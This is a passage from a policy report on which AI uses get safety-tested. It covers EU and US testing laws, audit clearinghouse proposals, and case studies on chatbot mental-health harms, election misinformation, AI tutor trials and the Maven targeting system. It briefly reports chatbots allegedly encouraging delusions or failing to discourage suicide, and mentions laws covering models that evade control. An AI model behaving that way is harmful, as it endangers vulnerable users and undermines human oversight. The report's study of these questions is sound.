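A funder could run an experiment to better separate the explanations for why some languages get little testing. It could take 30 such languages with similar numbers of speakers and randomly assign ten to get a paid local team, ten to get a large new collection of text, and ten to get nothing for two years. If safety tests then appeared mainly in the first group, the shortage of evaluators would be the main obstacle. If they appeared equally in the first two groups, the shortage of text would matter about as much. To study commercial value,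 researchers could look at countries where a company has just begun to sell a cheap subscription. If testing rose there without new local teams, that would suggest that gaining customers leads to more testing.

Some local projects have produced useful tools. LionGuard 2 is a filter for harmful content in Singapore, where people often mix English with other languages. It uses categories of harm specific to the country and outperformed commercial filters across 17 benchmarks. Adding crudely translated training data made it worse. Singapore is rich and has a strong institute, so its success does not show that a poorer country could do the same. SAfriSenti is more encouraging for poorer countries, because its team controlled both the design and the computing without a grant. But it measures whether a tweet is positive or negative, and a test of medical advice would need clinicians' time as well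 as volunteers'.

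## Legal texts: what must be tested

A law can require a test that no developer, donor or university would otherwise have a reason to run. Its text shows which risks and uses lawmakers wanted assessed, but not whether anyone assesses them properly.

Most existing duties fall into two groups. Laws on general-purpose models focus on disasters, while laws on particular uses mostly concern decisions that institutions make about people, such as whom to hire. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice often gets little protection from either.

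| Law | Who must assess | What they must assess | Applies from | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developer | Severe risks that could spread widely | August 2025 | The Act does not require publication of results |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Provider of the system | Accuracy and risks in the intended use | December 2027 | No full test report, though buyers get accuracy figures |
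| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Manufacturer, with an outside check for all but the lowest-risk devices | Safety and performance for the intended medical purpose | May 2021 | A summary, for implants and the highest-risk devices |
| California's SB 53 | Largest developers | Catastrophic risk | January 2026 | The developer's methods and a summary of results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largest developers | Catastrophic risk | January 2027 | Much the same as in California |

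### The EU's two tracks

The AI Act's first track covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, run and document adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. Authorities must keep the information they receive confidential.

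The broad definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health or fundamental rights, if the harm comes from the model's advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. Bad medical advice from a chatbot with a billion users might qualify. In practice, however, developers can follow the code of practice, under which they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, they should also give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

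Providers of less capable general-purpose models mainly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. A threshold based on computing power makes sense for finding models that could help build a weapon, but it is a poor way to find models that make mistakes. The small models that gave the worst drug advice in Hausa would fall far below such a threshold.

The second track covers systems for specific high-risk uses. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists these uses, including filtering job applications, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits, and prioritising emergency calls. Before selling a system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds suited to its purpose.

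Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of hiring, credit and benefits systems carry out the required check, called a conformity assessment, themselves. Only biometric systems may need an outside body to do it, so the duty should produce many more first-party tests than third-party ones. Fortune describes the check as external, which is wrong for most of the list.

These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU approved an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the date for the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The EU can therefore enforce tests for catastrophic risk at least sixteen months before it can enforce tests of hiring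 software.

One reason for the delay is that nobody had written the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality. It covers company procedures, so a firm that sells credit-scoring software still has no official standard for how accurate the software must be.

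The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that systems on the market before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

A ban can also lead to testing without requiring it. As of this month, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The provider of an image generator can hardly know whether it complies without testing its safeguards.

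### Decisions about people and advice to people

The pairs below show how the EU's rules divide similar uses.

| Subject | A use with its own testing duty | A similar use that probably has none |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A hospital uses software sold for diagnosis | A patient asks a general chatbot whether to stop a drug |
| Law | A judge uses AI to research a case | A tenant asks what to do about an eviction notice |
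| Money | A bank scores a loan applicant | A borrower asks which debt to repay first |
| Benefits | An authority decides on a claim | A claimant asks whether to appeal |

The uses on the left involve either an institution with power over somebody or a product sold for a medical purpose. A good argument for regulating these first is that a rejected applicant can't ignore the bank's software the way a user can ignore a chatbot. The argument is weaker when the chatbot's user has no doctor or lawyer to ask instead.

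Medical advice from a general assistant falls outside the rules because the rules depend on a system's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk as a medical device only if device law already covers it and requires an outside assessment. European Commission guidance states that the Act does not extend product law to new products. The Medical Devices Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Two companies could therefore offer the same model, one as a diagnostic tool and the other as a general assistant, and only the first would need clinical evidence.

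Consumer health products are harder to classify. The list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which suggests a hospital deciding whom to treat first. ChatGPT Health, which Mount Sinai tested, helps a person at home decide whether to seek care at all. A regulator could argue that this is triage too, but the wording is ambiguous.

A broadly marketed chatbot may still be high-risk for the uses on the list. Under the Commission's draft, a provider is treated as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such a use. A chatbot's maker could therefore have to either test it for screening job applicants or consistently exclude that use.

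Excluding this use would be cheaper, but some small employers would probably paste applications into the chatbot anyway. An employer that changes the system's purpose can take on the provider's duties, including testing, without knowing it. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers choose the tests themselves, so the law is mainly a disclosure requirement, though it also holds them to their published commitments.

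The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Suppose a chatbot gave 60 people bad advice about their heart medication in separate conversations and all of them died. Those deaths would fall outside the definition because they would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed causes.

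New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes both as transparency laws and notes that the Illinois legislature went further by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among recent laws that are making evaluation a core part of frontier AI governance. This is weak evidence that the Connecticut law requires particular tests, because the same list includes California's and New York's laws, which let developers choose the tests.

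### What governance documents mention

MIT's *AI Governance Map* tries to give an overview of what policymakers worry about, which individual laws do not provide. It uses a language model to rate how well each of about 1,000 governance documents covers each risk in a standard list. The documents come from AGORA, a collection kept by a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Mentioned in the most documents | Mentioned in the fewest |
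|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

"Governance failure" should probably be removed from the list. According to an earlier version of the map, the language model did not interpret the term accurately enough for the result to be usable. MIT also found that the model tends to mark documents as covering a risk merely because they contain governance language. The collection consists mostly of US government documents in English, many of them proposals, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the world.

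A governance document can mention privacy in its preamble, set up a committee to study it, or require companies to have a privacy policy, without requiring anyone to test a model for leaks of personal data. The subjects covered in developers' reports also differ from those most common in governance documents. In the count by Reuel and colleagues, developers' reports mentioned environmental costs, one of the rarest subjects in the documents, more than twice as often as privacy, one of the most common. Anthropic discusses its models' possible welfare, although almost no governance document mentions it.

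The map can't show whether medical or legal advice is neglected, because it sorts documents by type of harm. Rules about wrong diagnoses and about faulty factory robots might both count as "lack of capability or robustness". The map may be more useful for showing how slowly policy reacts. Risks from interacting agents were among the least mentioned, yet by September 2026 a coalition was citing that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" in a letter to the US Senate.

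### American proposals of 2026

The proposals now before Congress would strengthen the duties but still focus mostly on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
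- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release and would rely on private "independent verification organisations" for the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

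Ideas outside Congress are more varied. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), notes that some proposals call for audits of particular uses, while others would certify models against specific claims or create a single testing body. Only an audit of a particular use guarantees that someone examines a use such as tenancy advice.

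Some supporters of verification openly give everyday harms a lower priority. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends an earlier bill that made verification mandatory for catastrophic risks. For "everyday but serious risks", such as a chatbot that steers a teenager towards self-harm, it points to voluntary markets that states are building. The companies with the worst chatbots could stay out of those markets.

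Consumer groups have accepted a similar order of priorities, at least for now. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media both signed the letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The letter asks for mandatory independent audits of advanced models and mentions extra child-safety rules for chatbots only as one of several other measures that deserve attention. A coalition may agree more easily on preventing catastrophe than on addressing a long list of ordinary harms, which would help explain the bills' priorities.

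### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists addresses a different problem, which is that AI companies currently test their own models or choose who tests them. It contrasts this with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word, and with company accounts, which accredited auditors check. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would stand between these companies and their auditors.

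The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, under direct government oversight. It would collect fees from companies that opt in, which would give new auditing firms a steadier income. It would also assign an auditor to each job, so that the company could not choose a friendly one.

The Federation prefers this to a government testing agency partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* weakened agencies' independence from the president. If agencies' technical judgement becomes less independent, private auditors under public supervision might be more stable. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and a president who wanted to influence audits could pressure it instead.

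An invented example shows what neutral assignment could achieve. Suppose four auditors each detect 90% of serious faults and a fifth detects 50%. A company that wants an easy pass hires the fifth. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the average chance of detection is:

(4/5 × 90%) + (1/5 × 50%) = 82%

Random assignment also gives auditors less reason to be lenient, since leniency no longer wins them customers. In practice, assignment could not be entirely random, because an expert in hacking may know nothing about medicine.

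The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan because a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that buyers' distrust of firms that disclose nothing would partly offset this. If any company could get a credible audit, refusing one would look more suspicious. A refusal would matter to a hospital choosing a supplier, but probably not to someone using a free chatbot.

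Accreditation could widen or narrow coverage, depending on who qualifies. Tech Policy Press, in its plan for a pooled fund, suggests requiring a track record in red teaming and strong internal security. These conditions are sensible for anyone handling an unreleased model, but they would exclude a legal aid charity that knows which mistakes get tenants evicted. A clearinghouse could avoid this by accrediting firms by subject, and by letting the charity test the public product while specialists do the tests that require confidential access.

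As with a pooled fund, someone would also have to decide which risks and uses the auditors examine, because neutral assignment determines only who does the audits.

### Box-ticking and fixed lists

Critics of testing mandates worry that companies will do only what the text requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, which seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

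That law requires an annual bias audit that compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer can argue that its managers make the real decisions. An audit can also comply without testing whether the tool rejects disabled applicants or picks people who are good at the job.

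Fear of liability may make audits narrower still. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, cites a suggestion that auditors who could be sued for false assurance should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Certifying that a chatbot gives sound advice is much riskier for an auditor than certifying that a company ran a bias test. IAPP reports that an early version of the federal bill would have shielded verification organisations from liability. This would reduce the pressure to stick to yes-or-no questions, but it would also weaken auditors' incentive to be careful.

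NTIA is also concerned that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. This resembles the prediction from economic theory that firms test less when they must disclose the results. A law can counter this effect by requiring testing as well as disclosure, but SB 53 does so only loosely.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. If she is right, some providers may avoid the listed uses or define their products to fall outside the list, and the law would then lead to fewer tests than one would expect from its text.

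The main reply is that regulation is one of the few things that makes developers test, as one developer told Reuel and colleagues. That is only one remark, but a change at Google DeepMind also suggests that regulation influences developers. In July 2025 the EU published its code of practice, which names manipulation as one of four risks, and two months later Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list of severe risks. The company may have planned the change anyway, so the timing does not prove that the code caused it.

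This reply answers the charge that mandates achieve nothing, but it makes the worry about fixed lists more serious, because if developers test what the law lists, its omissions matter more. For example, the code defines harmful manipulation mainly in terms of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, which leaves out a single vulnerable user.

The European Commission must review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year. It can add uses without a full legislative process, but only within the eight areas the Act already names. Legal advice to the public might fit under one of these, "administration of justice". Health is not among them, so adding medical advice from a general chatbot might require a new law.

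## Case reports: when a neglected use begins to be tested

Adding a use to the AI Act's list can take years, but a lawsuit or a newspaper story can put a developer under pressure within days. If that pressure leads to testing, the testing should begin after the lawsuit or story. Four uses have enough of a public record to check this: mental health support, election information, tutoring and military targeting.

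Dates can rule out some explanations, because a lawsuit can't have caused an earlier test. But a lawsuit didn't necessarily cause a later test, which the developer may have been planning anyway. Four cases are also too few to show how often harm leads to testing, especially since three of them are well documented largely because somebody ran tests.

### Chatbots and mental health

In October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. She alleged that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, brought a similar suit against OpenAI.

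OpenAI was already testing for suicide and self-harm, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls these measures "longstanding". But in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in the same month as the Raine suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. Its tests apparently included too few of the long conversations in which the safeguards failed.

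On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An estimated 0.15%, including some of the same users, showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

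OpenAI warns that these estimates may change a lot, because such cases are rare and hard to detect. If 1,500 of every million users are at risk, a detector that finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake.

In the same announcement, OpenAI made its new tests of emotional reliance and mental health a standard step before each release. On the new mental health test, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 27% of the time and the October version 92%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers on mental health from the October version than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time across the areas they rated.

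The Raine suit may well have sped up this work, but it can't have prompted all of it. Phang and colleagues had published their large study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT months before the suit. More than 170 clinicians helped with the October changes "over the last few months", so some of that work may have begun before the suit was filed in August.

Outside tests followed, including one by Stamatis and colleagues in 2026. OpenAI has since worked on recognising danger that becomes clear only from signals spread across many messages. For now, it limits this work to self-harm and harm to others.

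Litigation continued after the extra testing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

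These suits could also reveal internal documents. A memo showing when and why OpenAI commissioned its distress tests would be much better evidence of cause than the dates of its announcements.

### Election information

Tests of AI answers about elections have followed the electoral calendar more closely than any known harm. On 25 January 2024, at the start of a presidential election year, more than 40 election officials and other experts met to test five models on 26 questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. All five models were wrong about how to register in Nevada. Four missed that the state allows same-day registration, so a voter who asked shortly before the election and believed them might have stayed home.

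Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2's interface for software developers, not Meta's public chatbot. Proof News accepted that the two might behave differently, but pointed out that many apps are built on developer interfaces, so voters may use these models without knowing it. In February, Anthropic announced a pop-up that would send voters to a nonpartisan website, but it did not appear in the developer interface.

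Testing of chatbots' answers about elections grew before the November 2026 midterms. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a May test in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers contained a factual error. In September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined 2,400 answers from six models about ten states. When the questions were in English and phrased generally, 29% of the answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated.

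The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to run the largest test. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test covered 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and search tools, and found significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR on 2 November, the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

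Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that, in data from October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. NPR also ran a small test, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed.

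OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic argued that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Meta made essentially the same objection in 2024. According to McQue, the nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's public website. The dispute is likely to recur, because evaluators who want tens of thousands of answers will usually need to automate their questions. They could largely settle it by also asking a random sample of the questions on the public site and publishing both sets of answers.

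The fall from 51% in 2024 to 13.9% in 2026 may not reflect progress, because the tests used different questions and models and defined errors differently. States United's *AI and Elections* follows the same two products, ChatGPT and Google AI, and finds that their accuracy is rising, which is better evidence of improvement. But it also finds that the products sent voters to the state's official election website less than half the time.

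By 20 October 2026, OpenAI had built official information about registration, deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT in the United States. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) shows that it had announced the plan before the autumn, so the October test can't have prompted the change, though the earlier tests might have. ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten comes from answers collected throughout October, some perhaps before the change. Repeating the same questions would show whether the change helped.

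All these tests measure wrong answers, which do harm only if a voter acts on them. McQue cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. That is about a fifth of adults, but only some of them would ask about voting, and many would see the correct date elsewhere.

### Three trials of AI tutors

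One of the first documented harms of AI tutors came from an experiment, and the main tests of these tutors were not prompted by a lawsuit or scandal. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

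Three randomised trials reported in 2026 then showed very different effects. The table gives these effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' results are spread.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Google's Gemini | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | The university's own, built on GPT-4o |
| Who ran the trial | Google and its partner Fab AI | Two economists | University staff |
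| Who supported it | Google.org and the Gates Foundation | A US foundation, two Canadian research councils and the poverty research centre J-PAL | Apparently the university |
| Size | 1,763 students | 18 schools | 2,379 students |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in maths per school year | −0.29 to −0.37 SD in course grades |
| Use of the tutor | 69% of students reached the 12-hour target | The median student wrote to it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | About 15% of students with access |

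#### Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which pairs of students shared a device during ordinary lessons that their teachers had designed around an AI tutor. The estimated gain would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Because the trial randomised only 48 classrooms, the gain could plausibly be as small as 0.03 standard deviations or as large as 0.49.

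Stronger students gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one SD above the average would gain about 0.45 SD, compared with only about 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. For a school that wants to help students who are behind, the estimate for weaker students matters more than the headline result.

Google has an obvious interest in a good result, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the maths tests and calculated the scores without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, names the supporters and promises results from further countries. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, lists the trial's data as unavailable, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

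#### Tennessee

Khan Academy supplied data and guidance for the Tennessee trial but did not design or run it. Students with the AI tutor also used Khan Academy's practice website, while the comparison classes had their usual remedial lessons, often with other maths software. The gains were about what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from the website without AI. Only 14.5% of students' messages to the tutor contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

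In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Khan, emphasises a higher figure, 0.14 SD. This is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. It also covers the whole programme, so it provides little evidence of whether the AI tutor helped. Even when a trial is independent, the developer can choose which of its results to publicise.

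Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, and later redesigned the student experience because students were not asking for help. Both decisions seem to be based on the organisation's own observations, since the January change came seven months before the trial's results.

#### Maryland

The University of Maryland first tried its AI tutor in a few dozen classes. The official who oversaw that pilot said in the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* that "the anecdotal reports have been pretty good". *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost then asked for a proper study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students, and that researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to use it.

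In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that students with access to the tutor got lower grades and participated much less in online course activities. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

It is hard to believe that the tutor harmed only the students who used it. According to Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, only about 15% of students with access did, so each would have to lose about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15) to lower the average by 0.37. University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who never used the tutor. Instructors may have taught differently once their class had a tutor, or the 15 instructors who got it may have happened to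 be harsher graders. With so few instructors, chance is a serious possibility.

The trial still influenced the university's decision to put the wider rollout on hold and tell instructors to use the tutor as a structured supplement to their teaching. The test, the result and the decision are all on the public record, which is rare.

#### Why the results differ

How schools used the tutors is a more likely explanation for the different results than whether developers or independent researchers did the study. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the tutor, while in the other two trials students mostly had to choose to ask it for help. Maryland's results were poor even though the university built the tutor and the paper was co-written by the provost and the official who ran the pilot.

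*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also fits this explanation. In the trial of 7,200 students, instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning improved. A benchmark of the underlying models could not have predicted this improvement, because it depended on what teachers and students did.

### The Maven targeting system

Palantir's Maven software uses AI to help the US military find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

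AI's role in that strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Some earlier test results are public. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. These figures cover only one task and an older version of Maven. They show that the military had measured Maven's accuracy, but the public learned the result from a journalist.

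Maven may have been tested even though no other results have been published. If the military tested it and kept the results secret, commanders could still have fixed faults or restricted its use, but if nobody ran the relevant test, they had no result to act on. The remedy for secrecy is to let someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, see the results and report whether the tests were adequate. If the test is missing, someone has to design and run it.

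A good test of image recognition might have missed the faults that officials describe. A system can identify a building correctly and still rely on an old record of what the building is for. Testers could check for this by slipping outdated records into an exercise and counting how many the staff catch at wartime speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work at once.

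Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A developer that doesn't know how a customer uses its model can hardly test that use, so the military or Palantir would have to run the relevant tests.

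### What came before the tests

The table adds a fifth case, which concerns the people who label data for AI companies. Researchers could find no outside evaluation prompted by the documented harm in this case.

| Case | Wide use | Documented harm | Early public test | Who tested | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | From late 2022, with ChatGPT | Suicides described in lawsuits from October 2024 | OpenAI's study of emotional reliance, 2025 | OpenAI, then outsiders | OpenAI added two areas to its standard tests |
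| Election information | About a fifth of US adults search with chatbots | Wrong answers, with no lost votes traced to them | January 2024 | Officials, journalists and nonprofits | ChatGPT now includes official voting information |
| Tutoring | School tutors from 2023 | Worse exam results in a 2025 experiment | The same experiment | Developers, economists and a university | Maryland postponed its rollout |
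| Military targeting | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in 2026 | The Minab strike, with AI's role in dispute | Accuracy figures in the press, 2024 | The US military | No findings published by 26 November |
| Data labelling | Before ChatGPT's release | Low pay and trauma, reported in January 2023 | None found | Nobody, as far as is known | Developers' reports still said nothing in mid-2025 |

Of these cases, mental health is the only one in which a lawsuit came shortly before a clear expansion of testing. It is also the one in which victims' families could sue a wealthy company, which fits the theory that liability gives developers a reason to test. A voter who misses a deadline or a student who gets a lower grade would find it much harder to prove that a chatbot was responsible, and few lawyers would represent them.

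In 2024 journalists helped to run the election test, while in 2026 NPR publicised a test that a nonprofit had already paid for. The companies responded to the publicity within days, but there is little evidence yet that it led them to run more tests of their own.

The election and tutoring cases suggest that a decision with a known date can prompt testing, though this trigger gets less attention than lawsuits or scandals. Voters need correct answers by election day, and Maryland had to decide whether to offer its tutor to everyone. A known date lets evaluators plan a test and gives people a reason to read the result. Uses that spread gradually, such as asking a chatbot about debt, have no such date.

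In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT safer, and that some described the work as traumatic. More than two years later, Reuel and colleagues still found no outside evaluation of any model that covered labour conditions. They counted results about named models, so their count would not include an investigation of a contractor as an employer. Outsiders' lack of access to pay records is a likelier reason for the gap than a lack of press attention.

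Data labelling at least got news coverage. If a patient in northern Nigeria stopped taking her tuberculosis drugs on a chatbot's advice, her records would probably show only a relapse. No one could write a case report about the chatbot's role unless a doctor asked where she got the advice.

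## Ranking possible evaluations by expected harm

Funders who wait for case reports will keep missing harms like the Nigerian patient's relapse. They could estimate in advance how much harm each possible test would prevent, and pay first for the tests that prevent the most per dollar. Many of these estimates would be rough, but tests can differ in value by a factor of a hundred or more, so a rough estimate is often enough to choose between them.

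### From expected harm to the value of a test

A test removes none of a use's expected harm by itself. It has to find a fault that nobody knew about, somebody has to change a decision because of it, and the change has to work. Each step depends on the one before, so we multiply:

value of a test = exposures × chance of harm × severity × chance of a new finding × chance that the finding changes a decision × share of the harm then removed

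Dividing this by the cost of the test gives the harm prevented per dollar, which is the figure to rank by. The first three terms are the expected harm from the use, and the last three describe the test. Another test of a very dangerous use can therefore rank low if evaluators already know the use's main faults or nobody would act on the result.

The formula counts harm to everyone, whereas a developer would rank the same tests by its own savings. It also leaves out the benefit of learning that a tool is safe. If a clinic refuses a safe tool because nobody has tested it, a reassuring result would help patients even though the test found no fault. The formula therefore undervalues tests of uses where people are too cautious.

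### Three tests compared

The figures in this example are invented.

| Per year | A: coding help | B: medication advice in a low-resource language | C: a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 100 million | 2 million | 1 (the whole year) |
| Chance of harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Severity | 1 | 5 | 100 million |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
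| Chance of a new finding | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it changes a decision | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share of harm then removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Harm prevented | 12.5 | 600 | 30 to 3,000 |
| Cost of the test | $1 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Harm prevented per $1 million | 12.5 | 1,200 | 6 to 600 |

One unit of severity is the harm from a typical damaging error in code. On this scale, harm to one patient is as bad as five such errors, and the catastrophe is as bad as harm to 20 million patients.

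Test B, which covers medication advice, ranks first, although people ask for coding help fifty times as often. Its value per dollar is 96 times that of test A. The difference in expected harm accounts for only a factor of ten, and most of the rest comes from the chance of a new finding, which is twelve times as high for medication advice because hardly anyone has tested it.

Test B also ranks above test C over the whole range, even though the catastrophe may have ten times the expected harm, because test C costs ten times as much and would remove less of the harm. Test C would rank higher only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 500.

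This result depends heavily on whether anyone acts on the findings. Suppose the medication advice comes from small models people have already downloaded, and the chance that a finding changes a decision is 0.02 instead of 0.2. Test B then prevents only 60 units of harm, and its value falls to 120 units per million dollars. Test C would then rank first if the yearly chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 5,000, which is well within the range.

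A funder who can't narrow that range should use the average value rather than the middle of the range. If the two ends are equally likely, test C is worth 303 per million dollars on average, nearly all of it from the high end. Using the middle of the range, 1 in 10,000, would give only 60.

### Finding out the chance of harm

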